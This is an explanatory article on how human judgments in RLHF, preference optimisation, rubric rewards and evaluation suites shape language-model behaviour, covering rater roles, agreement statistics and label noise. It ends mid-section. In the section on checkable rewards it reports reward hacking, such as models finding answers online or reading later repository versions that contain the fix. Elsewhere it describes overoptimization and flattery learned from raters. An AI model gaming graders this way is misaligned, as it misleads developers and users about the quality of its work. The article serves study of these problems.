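# How Human Judgments in Evaluation Suites and RLHF Shape AI Behaviour

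## How human judgments reach a model's behaviour

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get most of their knowledge from pretraining, in which a program adjusts the model until it is good at predicting the next word in a huge body of text. A model fresh from this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

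Much of that further training relies on human judgment. People compare, rate and grade what a model produces, and a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses their judgments to change the model. Researchers call these people annotators, labelers, evaluators or contractors; the word "rater" covers them all.

Judgments also reach a model through evaluation suites, which are sets of tasks with a scoring method. Running a suite does not change the model, but the scores affect its behaviour when a developer trains on them or uses them to decide which version to keep and whether to release it.

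### One prompt through RLHF

Lambert offers two possible replies to a user who says he is panicking about a presentation he has to give tomorrow. One bluntly tells him to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other opens with sympathy, suggests a single practice run and one or two points to remember, and recommends rest.

In RLHF, the developer samples two replies to a prompt from the model, usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate answers that people wrote. A rater reads both replies and picks one, say the warmer one. The developer stores the prompt with the chosen and rejected replies. This record is called a comparison, and a collection of comparisons is called preference data. In the simplest set-up, the record doesn't include why the rater chose that reply or how close the choice was.

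Training needs far more verdicts than raters can give, so the developer next builds a substitute for the rater. This is the reward model, a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. To get numbers out of mere choices, the developer needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

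Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two answers, and r(x, A) is the score of answer A to that prompt. σ is the logistic function, which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If the warm reply scores one point more than the blunt one, the formula predicts that raters will pick it about 73 times in 100. A two-point lead raises that to 88, and a three-point lead to 95. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding five points to every answer's score doesn't change it.

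Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) expresses this as minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over all stored comparisons. If the warm reply scores one point higher than the blunt one, a rater who picks the warm reply contributes 0.31 to that average and a rater who picks the blunt reply contributes 1.31, so the less expected choice has a larger effect on the scores. The formula gives each answer the same score for every rater, and the fitting cannot distinguish a real difference in quality from a mistake that many raters share.

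Now the language model trains against the reward model. It receives prompts, this time without any human verdict, and produces answers, which the reward model scores. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), then shifts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Formally, the training looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

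E stands for the average over prompts x from the training set and answers y that π gives to them, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π₀ is the model as it was before this stage. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under π to its probability under π₀, averaged over the answers that π gives. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behaviour diverges. The developer sets β, the penalty for each unit of divergence.

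The penalty exists because a reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those the raters saw. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty also preserves variety, since a model trained without it can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Training too hard against the reward model leads to overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

How much a small difference in score matters depends on β. The model that exactly maximises the objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model gave the two replies equally often and the warm one scores one point higher. With β at 1, the trained model gives the warm reply 73 times for every 27 blunt ones, which matches the raters' own split. With β at 0.1, the odds become about 22,000 to 1, so the model gives the warm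 reply practically every time, even though only a moderate majority of raters preferred it.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. They rearranged the exact solution to express the scores in terms of the model: r(x, y) equals β times the logarithm of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x), the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so this term cancels. The formula for the rater's choice then contains only the language model's own probabilities, and the developer can fit the model directly to the comparisons. Each update makes the winning answer more likely and the losing one less likely, most strongly where the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round.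 In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or improved on existing methods in summarisation and short dialogue. The raters' job stays the same. Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats DPO as the RLHF pipeline without its last two steps, the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

### From robot clips to InstructGPT

RLHF in roughly this form dates from 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train simulated robots and Atari game players on goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as a backflip. Raters watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked which they preferred. They could also call the two equal, or say they could not compare them, in which case the team dropped the pair. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average. About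 an hour of feedback was enough to teach the backflip, and across the experiments people judged less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

The team fitted its reward model with the Bradley-Terry model and likened the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates each player's chance of winning. The team also assumed a 10% chance that the rater had answered at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a steady rate even when one clip is plainly better.

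Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to general requests at OpenAI and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test of sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful outputs. The contractors wrote example answers for about 13,000 training prompts and ranked outputs for prompts in a second set of 33,000. Each ranking covered four to nine outputs. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so a single ranking could yield a lot of data, though the comparisons were far from independent. The reinforcement-learning stage then used 31,000 prompts without human labels.

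Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the pretrained model it came from, 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3 with 175 billion. Raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In a side experiment, reward models predicted the choices of the raters whose judgments they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of other raters 69.6% of the time, so a reward model predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater would have.

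The same contractors also judged the finished models, so the headline result partly tests whether InstructGPT had learned its own graders' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues checked this with a separate set of raters who had produced no training data, and these raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The instructions also changed between the two jobs, from putting helpfulness to the user first in training to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure aligns the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than with human values at large.

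Every developer who repeats the exercise faces similar choices. Coyne lists them as whom to hire, what to ask, how to check the answers, and how to combine the verdicts when several raters judge the same output. The last choice often gets little attention. If ten raters split six to four, the developer can record the result as a single win or as a 60% preference, and a reward model learns something different from each.

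### What an evaluation suite contains

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer Anthropic, defines an evaluation suite as a collection of tasks designed to measure specific capabilities or behaviours. The guide covers agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps. A suite for a customer-support agent might include tasks on refunds, cancellations and complaints that need escalation. Each task specifies the model's input and what counts as success. A grader, which can be code, a language model or a person, then scores the attempt. Evaluators run each task several times because outputs vary between runs.

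People make most of the decisions behind an evaluation score, even though it looks like a machine's reading. They write the tasks. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed, and it recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. People usually supply the answer key too, and it can be too narrow. In one benchmark task about booking a flight, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but it failed because the person who wrote the task had not foreseen that solution.

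Even when code grades a model's answers, people write the tests. Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because the answer key listed "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so their results could not be reproduced exactly. After these problems were fixed and the team switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the software through which a model acts as an agent, the score was 95%. Because the scaffold also changed, the increase can't be attributed to the grading fixes alone, but it came from people's decisions about the test, not from a change to the model.

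Open-ended tasks need a different kind of grading. A person can grade the output, which Anthropic considers the gold standard but also slow and expensive. More often, the grader is an AI judge, a language model that usually follows a rubric, or written list of criteria. People write or approve the rubric and check the judge. Anthropic advises comparing the judge's grades closely with those of human experts, letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, and using a separate judge for each criterion. Once the grades match well, occasional human review is enough. A very large number of automatic grades therefore rely on a small sample of expert judgments, and whatever the experts overlooked in the sample goes unchecked in the rest.

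### Four routes from a score to behaviour

Developers can use a suite's scores to reward a model during training, choose among candidate models, and decide whether to release one. The scores can also form a public ranking on which developers compete.

The link to reward is the most direct, because a task with a grader provides most of what reinforcement learning needs. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at the start-ups that supply them with "RL environments". These are simulated workplaces, such as a code repository or a copy of a spreadsheet program, that come with tasks and graders. Customers can use the same package for training or benchmarking, and one start-up employee estimated that demand for training was 10 to 20 times demand for benchmarks. In a talk published by AI Engineer, Will Brown of Prime Intellect,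 a company in this business, said that environments and evals "are really the same thing". He has a commercial interest in the claim, but the interviews support it as far as the components are concerned. Training reinforces whatever behaviour the grader accepts, including behaviour its author never meant it to accept.

Choosing among candidate models works more slowly and does not appear in the training code. Ouyang and colleagues trained their supervised model for 16 passes over the data because reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving, even though a standard measure of fit on unseen examples got worse after the first pass. They then picked the final version by its reward-model score. They also used the reward model to choose instructions for their GPT-3 baseline. Two of the researchers each spent an hour writing instructions to put in front of its prompts, and the team used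 the ones whose results scored higher. A developer who tries a hundred versions and keeps the top scorer has optimised against the scoring method, whether or not the score ever enters a training update.

An evaluation suite that tests only whether a model searches the web when it should will favour a model that searches for almost everything. Anthropic faced this problem while working on web search for its chatbot. The team wrote tasks that call for a search, such as checking the weather, but someone also had to think of including tasks that the model should answer from what it already knows, such as who founded Apple. The team revised the prompts and the suite many times before the balance was right.

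A release decision is a developer's choice to ship, delay or withdraw a model. It affects which behaviour the public meets, even when the model itself stays the same. For this purpose, Anthropic describes regression suites made of tasks the system already handles, so the pass rate should stay near 100% and a drop means something has broken. It calls automated suites the first line of defence before launch, alongside people reading transcripts, and warns that they create false confidence when they do not match real use. OpenAI has also published an account of how evaluation results enter its launch reviews. A suite can only detect faults for which somebody wrote a task.

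Public rankings add the judgments of people outside the companies that develop models. Some rankings compare models on a fixed set of tasks, and others use the votes of visitors who read two models' answers side by side. Buyers look at these scores and also run their own tests. Qodo, a start-up that sells code review, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because its own tests consisted of short coding tasks and missed the gains on longer ones. Because buyers look at public scores, developers have reason to do well on popular benchmarks. Anthropic notes that scores on SWE-bench Verified, which uses Python projects' own tests to check whether a model has fixed real bugs in them, rose from 40% to above 80% in a year. Barber and Denain report that vendors sell training tasks similar to that benchmark, and that Prime Intellect pays bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks. Neither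 Anthropic nor Barber and Denain say how much of the rise came from practice on similar tasks. But benchmarks clearly influence training tasks, so the criteria used to rank a model can also be used to reward it during training.

### Checkable rewards

RLHF is now one of several methods used in post-training, the work that follows pretraining. Lambert, in the September 2026 edition, lists three. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the format of answers. Preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF, shapes style and subtle qualities that are hard to quantify. The newest method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the output, for example by confirming that the answer to an equation is right or that code passes its tests. Barber and Denain trace the current growth of this kind of training to OpenAI's o1, which trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable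 answers. They report that training on office tasks, such as filing reports and updating customer records, has grown rapidly since then. They also cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year.

People still write what the program checks. Interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000, and several companies that once sold mainly human-labelled data, including Surge and Mercor, now sell environments too. Careless work is a concern here, as it was with raters. One researcher asked how a developer can be sure that the contractors who write the tasks are "not just using LLMs", and whether anyone has verified the work. Interviewees named reward hacking as the chief threat to quality. A model may get full marks by finding the solution online, or by reading later versions of a code repository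 in which a human programmer has already fixed the fault. Others pointed out that many programs pass the tests but only some are well designed, and all of them receive the same reward.

Errors in ratings and errors in tests also spread differently. A rater's careless click is one record among tens of thousands, and unrelated slips partly cancel out. A faulty test produces the same wrong result on every attempt it applies to, and training runs make many attempts at each task. Interviewees said they wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One person's oversight in writing a grader can therefore become a systematic error.

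Much of what users want has no checkable answer, and here developers have turned to rubrics. In the method of *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each prompt has its own checklist, an AI judge scores the model's attempts against it, and the score is the training reward. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = w₁ · s₁(x, y) + w₂ · s₂(x, y) + … + w_K · s_K(x, y)

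K is the number of criteria, s₁ is the judge's score for answer y on the first criterion, and w₁ is the weight of that criterion. The sum replaces the reward model's score in the training objective. The rest of the objective, including the penalty for divergence, stays the same. For the user with the presentation, a rubric might give three points for a usable plan, two for sympathy and one for brevity. Somebody sets these weights, and anyone who sees the rubric can dispute them, whereas in ordinary RLHF the relative weight of sympathy and brevity emerges from thousands of choices that nobody had to justify.

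In this literature, a constitution is a list of general principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, that apply to every prompt. Shan and Shao treat it as the same kind of object as a rubric, but less detailed. They also cover a growing number of methods in which a language model drafts the rubric for each prompt or revises it during training. People's judgments then shape the rubric less directly, through the principles or preference data the drafting model works from. Shan and Shao warn that when the rubric and model change together, they can form a feedback loop and the criteria can drift.

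## What counts as a good judgment

Suppose nine raters call a chatbot's reply fine and a tenth calls it harmful. The tenth may have misread the company's policy, be the only one who has worked on a crisis line, or belong to a group that the reply would hurt. The developer must decide what the raters are there to do before it can know whether to discard that vote. Coyne distinguishes three possible roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority, and argues that developers rarely make clear which one they have in mind.

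### Three roles for a rater

Under extension, raters apply the designers' views to cases that the designers have no time to judge. A good judgment is the one the designers would have made, so they can always overrule a rater. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT. Its researchers used a chat room to answer raters' questions about hard cases, and marked down applicants who agreed with the team less than 75% of the time.

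When judgments serve as evidence, raters know something that the designers don't. This may be a fact, such as whether a drug dose is right, or a community's beliefs, such as which words it finds offensive. Designers who disagree with these raters have a reason to change their own minds. Coyne puts Anthropic's early RLHF work in this category. In 2022, Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not filter them by agreement.

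When raters act as authorities, they help decide how the model should behave, and their verdict counts because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". A single rater doesn't have this authority, but a group might if the developer consents to it and selects the members at random or to represent the population. Coyne's examples include "jury learning", a method from Gordon and colleagues (2022) in which the person building a classifier chooses which groups of raters should determine its output, and in what proportions.

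Coyne defends the authority role against several objections. One is that "authority" seems too grand a word for people who compare replies. Coyne replies that he means only that their verdict gives the developer a reason to act, even if the developer thinks it mistaken. Another is that developers usually ask whether a reply is harmful or helpful, which sounds like a request for information. Coyne answers that many questions are too open to be requests for information, and that someone who says which of two replies she prefers need not be reporting any fact. The most serious objection is that the developer sets up the process and the raters answer to the developer. Coyne compares this to governments creating agencies and then letting them operate independently. The comparison holds only if the developer really does give raters that independence, and Coyne concedes that developers seldom explicitly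 consent to being bound.

The role affects every later choice about the raters:

| Role | Whom to recruit | How the question might read | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which reply best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own answers, or with other raters' | Majority verdict, treating dissent as noise |
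| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this reply harmful? | Compare raters with each other | Majority verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Not by agreement or by the designers' answers | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this reply? | Not by agreement or by the designers' answers | A question of fairness, with majority rule as a starting point |

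### One reply in each role

A user tells a chatbot that he has hurt himself, doesn't want to see a doctor and needs to know how to look after the wound. The chatbot explains basic first aid, lists the signs that call for urgent care, gives a crisis-line number and asks whether he is safe. Is this reply harmful?

For a rater in the extension role, a good judgment is one that follows the company's policy. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes detailed guides, called taxonomies, that set out what ideal and undesired replies look like. If such a guide allowed first aid alongside crisis resources, the rater should mark the reply harmless, even if she would have refused to answer. If two out of three raters say "harmless", the third has probably misread the guide, and the policy team can check it to settle the disagreement.

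In the evidence role, judges assess whether the reply makes the user more or less likely to come to harm. The developer needs clinicians for this and probably also people who have harmed themselves, since Coyne argues that outsiders often fail to anticipate how a decision will hurt those it affects. Company policy has no bearing on the answer, and if the evidence indicates that the approved reply drives users away from help, the policy is wrong.

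Condorcet's jury theorem supports taking the majority view here. If each of three raters is right 70% of the time and they err independently, their majority is right about 78% of the time, and more raters improve it further. The theorem fails when raters share a mistake. Experts may also have no common answer to converge on. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), the three psychiatrists were especially divided over replies about suicide and self-harm.

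The developer could instead ask a sample of the public whether most people would find the reply acceptable. If 60% say yes, that percentage is the finding, though it is weak evidence of how the reply affects the user.

People who agree on the clinical facts could still disagree about how far a chatbot should go along with an adult's wish to avoid doctors. A developer that treats this as a question for the authority role would put it to a representative panel, without screening members for clinical knowledge or agreement with its staff, and would treat a 60–40 vote as a decision. So the same reply could be harmless under the policy, harmful in the clinicians' opinion and permissible to the panel, even if every rater did their job properly.

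### What goes wrong when roles mix

Developers may hope to get several of these things from one set of ratings, and Coyne thinks some combinations work. Evidence and authority can go together, as they do in a jury, whose verdict carries weight both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random. Extension is incompatible with authority, because screening raters for agreement with the designers removes the independence that would give them authority. Extension usually conflicts with evidence too, unless the designers want the model to follow the facts, in which case they should recruit people who know the facts.

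OpenAI's work on self-harm appears to fit this exception. The company wrote the taxonomies, had outside experts review them, and used more than 170 clinicians for tasks such as writing ideal replies and rating the model's. It said it wanted the model to follow "sound clinical judgment". But its automated tests measure compliance with the taxonomies, and in its account, OpenAI does not say whose view prevails when a clinician thinks a taxonomy is wrong.

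Coyne uses the term self-defeat for a pipeline whose parts work against each other. A developer might recruit raters to learn what a community finds offensive, then remove those who disagree with the designers. Or it might recruit a varied group to learn about different kinds of harm, then average away the differences. Coyne finds minor cases in published work. For example, Bai and colleagues relied on their raters' independent judgment but also ran a chat channel for discussing hard cases, which let the researchers' views influence the raters.

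Vague instructions cause what Coyne calls fragmentation. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One rater could judge this by company policy, another by her own conscience, and a third by what she guesses most people think. The reward model then learns from answers to several different questions. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why raters often agree so little, though he does not test the idea.

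Research on simpler labelling tasks shows that people's labels depend on the question they are asked. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) used four invented rules: a dress code, a school-meal policy, a pet policy for an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each rule banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Some online workers said only whether each feature was present in an item, and the researchers counted a violation if a worker saw any of the three. Others read the rule and said whether the item broke it. Each rule had 2,000 items, and 20 people judged each item under each condition.

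The workers who only identified features produced more violations. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and under 8 for clothing and comments. Telling them the setting, such as an office or school for the clothes, did not remove the difference. People seem to be more lenient when they know they are judging a violation. The items were photographs and short comments rather than chatbot replies, so the gap may be a different size in RLHF.

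Coyne singles out misattribution as a particularly problematic failure. It occurs when a developer's public account of its raters does not match what the raters actually did. A company can claim that it deferred to experts or to a representative public while its own staff wrote the standard and filtered out dissent. Responsibility for harm then appears to shift towards the raters, although the company kept control.

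### Splitting the judgment

Coyne proposes that developers split the task into dimensions, each with its own raters, instructions, checks and way of combining votes, instead of asking for a single overall verdict. He argues that a better voting rule would not be enough because much of the trouble starts earlier, with recruitment and instructions.

The right role for each dimension depends mainly on what settles the question. The correct dose of a drug doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so the developer needs evidence from people who know. For whether a word is offensive, the developer needs evidence about the community, because the answer depends on what its members think. Where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard exists, the choice is between extension and authority. Coyne would leave tone to the designers, who have an interest in how their product sounds to customers.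 He would let representative raters decide whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy, because that decision affects the public. He also notes that extension has the advantage of keeping the company responsible for harm.

Different people would likewise judge different parts of the reply about the wound. Clinicians would judge the first aid and the assessment of risk, the designers would settle the tone, and a representative panel might decide how much weight to give the user's refusal to see a doctor.

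Some evaluation suites already split judgments into parts, but use the same kind of judge for every part. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested VERA-MH, an automated evaluation of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Its rubric has separate grades for detecting risk, asking about it, guiding the user to human care, keeping the conversation supportive and respecting the limits of AI. Clinicians judged all five, which makes sense for detecting risk but less sense for whether a chatbot should remind users that it is an AI, since that depends partly on how people want such systems to behave.

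An obvious objection to Coyne's proposal is that separate pipelines need more computing power, and post-training already takes up a growing share of it. Coyne grants this but replies that some developers already separate their pipelines to a degree, and he cites work in which ratings of separate aspects beat overall ratings. A harder problem is how to weigh the dimensions when they conflict, for example when the warmest reply is not the most medically cautious one. Coyne answers that an overall verdict also contains a weighting, but an implicit one. Developers can also ask whether designers, experts or representatives should set the weights. That is a fair reply, but in practice the developer will still choose who sets the weights.

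Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment suggests a limit to how finely a task can be split. They conclude that people judge violations holistically, and that spotting features and then applying a rule does not reproduce that judgment. Coyne's proposal is compatible with this as long as raters make a real judgment on each dimension. If they only tick off features and a formula produces the verdict, it may be harsher than any of them intended.

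### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. For *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on rating projects. They found that project teams rely mainly on agreement between raters, and they argue that agreement does not prove validity.

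If three raters all treat a crisis-line number as proof that a reply is safe, they will agree on nearly everything, but they will also all pass a reply that belittles the user and then gives the number. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on AI in education, likewise points out that a team can agree perfectly while sharing a misconception.

Pursuing agreement can make a measurement worse. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees had worked on trial transcripts, marking passages that stereotyped women. Speakers kept interrupting each other, so the researchers struggled to decide whether an exchange contained one such reference or three. They marked longer passages to raise agreement, so a remark made three times counted only once. But the interviewee pointed out that listeners are more affected by something they hear repeatedly.

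Validity also depends on the rater's role. Ratings that exactly reproduce a company's policy are valid when raters act as an extension of the company, but they may be useless as evidence of what helps someone in a crisis.

The most common way researchers check validity is to look through a sample and see whether the labels seem right. Eight of the ten interviewees did this, usually without recording the results. A stricter check is whether the ratings predict what they should. For replies about self-harm, that might be whether users go on to seek help. Another is whether the ratings reflect something they shouldn't. In 2019, Geva and colleagues found they could predict which worker had written an example in widely used language-understanding benchmarks, so the data contained information about individual workers as well as about language.

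Teams rarely check whether a rater gives the same answer on another day. Abercrombie and colleagues, cited by Harvey and colleagues, found such a test in 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing. The check matters because raters sometimes score identical content differently, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found.

### What agreement statistics measure

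The simplest agreement statistic is the percentage of items on which raters give the same label, and it can be misleading. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 replies. Each calls 90 of them safe, and they agree on 84:

| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: safe | 82 | 8 |
| Rater A: unsafe | 8 | 2 |

An agreement rate of 84% looks respectable. But if both raters had handed out their labels at random, they would on average have agreed on "safe" for 81 replies (0.9 × 0.9) and on "unsafe" for one (0.1 × 0.1), or 82 in total. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

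κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than chance. These raters' agreement is 2 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 18. Each rater calls ten replies unsafe, but they agree on only two of them, so a developer who wants to catch unsafe replies would get largely different lists from the two raters.

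The correction depends on how common each label is. If each rater had called 50 replies safe, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84% would give a kappa of 0.68. When one label dominates, kappa can be low even though the raters rarely differ. This is called the kappa paradox. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) describes a case from labelling user reviews of apps. The raters agreed more than 90% of the time, yet kappa suggested only moderate agreement. The researchers preferred another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.945. Whether AC1 is the better choice depends on what the labels are for. If the rare label is the one that matters, as with unsafe replies, a low kappa is a useful warning.

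Raw agreement percentages are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often each label was used. OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. For two clinicians, 71% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.42 if each called half the replies undesirable, but only 0.09 if each called one in five undesirable. OpenAI does not report what proportion its clinicians called undesirable.

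Krippendorff's alpha also compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, but it works with any number of raters, allows for missing ratings and can count small disagreements on a scale as less serious than large ones. The intraclass correlation, which suits numerical scores, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters and random error.

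For VERA-MH, Bentley and colleagues report an alpha of 0.77 among six clinicians who rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each conversation. All six worked for Spring Health, the company that carried out the study, and had trained on the same rating form. The result shows that trained clinicians can apply this rubric consistently. It does not show whether clinicians elsewhere would accept the rubric's standards, or whether chatbots that score well on it keep users safer.

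### When disagreement is a defect

The same raters can show high or low agreement depending on what the developer asks of them. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally found each post hateful, and their agreement was 0.20 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. The second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and reached 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the second with only a short definition, and reached 0.15.

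The detailed guidelines raised agreement, but a short definition did not. The higher agreement shows that people can apply someone else's view of what is hateful, but not that they share a view of their own.

Under extension, raters are only meant to apply somebody else's view, so low agreement is a defect. Röttger and colleagues describe it as a "call to action", because either the raters have misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. Low agreement is also a warning when raters supply evidence about a fact, since raters who disagree cannot all be right, though the question may just be hard.

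When the developer wants to know what a community thinks, or has asked representatives to decide, it should expect disagreement. Very high agreement on a contested question would be more suspicious, because screening or detailed instructions may have removed the differences the developer wanted to collect.

An agreement statistic doesn't show why raters disagree, and the remedy depends on the cause. Harvey and colleagues distinguish careless or tired raters, who need feedback or retraining, from unclear instructions, which need rewriting. Sometimes the item lacks necessary information, as when a short chat gives no clue whether the user is in danger, and the developer has to add context or drop the item. Sometimes the answer depends on the rater's values. In such cases, Harvey and colleagues suggest better instructions or a revised set of labels. That suits extension, but under authority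 it would suppress the opinions the developer needs.

They also describe how a label can be useless because of who chose it, however sensible it looks. This happens when the developer wants a human preference and the rater pastes in a chatbot's choice.

Asking the same rater again later helps separate settled opinions from random mistakes, and a "cannot tell" option helps identify items that nobody could judge. Without such checks, managers can easily blame the raters. Harvey and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that managers often treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of raters, even when the likelier explanation was an unclear task or an item with too little information.

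## What theory predicts when judgments are flawed

Some rating mistakes are random, as when a rater clicks the wrong button. Others are systematic, pushing many judgments in the same direction, as when raters keep choosing the more flattering of two replies. In the mathematics of RLHF, random error mostly weakens what the model learns, but training can turn a slight systematic error into a habit.

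### Random error

Take two replies, one accurate and one containing a factual mistake, and suppose that 80% of raters prefer the accurate one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds of winning. With enough comparisons, the reward model therefore puts the accurate reply ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points ahead. If 20% of all labels then flip at random, the accurate reply keeps four fifths of its own votes and picks up a fifth of the other reply's:

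0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The gap shrinks to ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75, but the accurate reply still leads. More generally, if a share p of raters prefers a reply and a share ε of labels flips, the recorded share is

½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

so the majority stays on the same side as long as ε is below one half. The factor 1 − 2ε also appears in the proofs of *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), which studies direct preference optimization on noisy labels.

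Random error makes each comparison less informative, so a developer needs more of them. The accurate reply's lead reaches twice its standard error after about 7 comparisons without random flips and about 27 with them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a simulation with 300,000 comparisons in which 33.6% of the labels differed from what a noiseless rater would have chosen. The trend predicted by the paper's theory still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. The theory also predicts that the trend takes more comparisons to emerge when labels are noisy.

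Experiments with human ratings gave similar results. For *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), researchers corrupted labels in HelpSteer2, a public set of human ratings, and trained reward models on the result. With a quarter of the labels corrupted at random, the reward model scored 80.4% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better reply. That score was competitive with training on clean labels. With entirely random labels, the model scored 53.2%, close to chance. Accuracy fell less on safety questions than on reasoning or difficult chats, perhaps because raters' preferences about safety are clearer.

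However, flips shrink large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones. If 99% of raters reject a reply with dangerous instructions, a 20% flip rate cuts its deficit from 4.60 points to 1.35. The same flip rate cuts the gap for a 55–45 style preference only from 0.20 to 0.12. Random error therefore makes a serious fault look less serious relative to a trivial one, even though the preferred reply still scores higher in both cases.

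Another way to model random error is to assume that raters make more mistakes when two replies are close in quality. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this with a "temperature" that divides every gap in quality. Doubling the temperature halves the gaps, so raters who would have labelled a pair correctly 90% of the time do so 75% of the time. The trained model depends on scores only through r/β, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty β, and the model moves less far in the same direction.

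Even a rater's consistent habit can act like random error if it is unrelated to the content of the replies. For example, some raters may mislabel a pair more often when the better reply is on the left. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that these unequal mislabeling rates are equivalent to a single rate for both positions. In practice, this requires the developer to shuffle the order of the replies.

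### Errors that lean one way

Suppose raters choose a flattering reply over an accurate one 55% of the time. The flattering reply then scores ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 points higher. Collecting more comparisons measures this gap more precisely but does not correct it.

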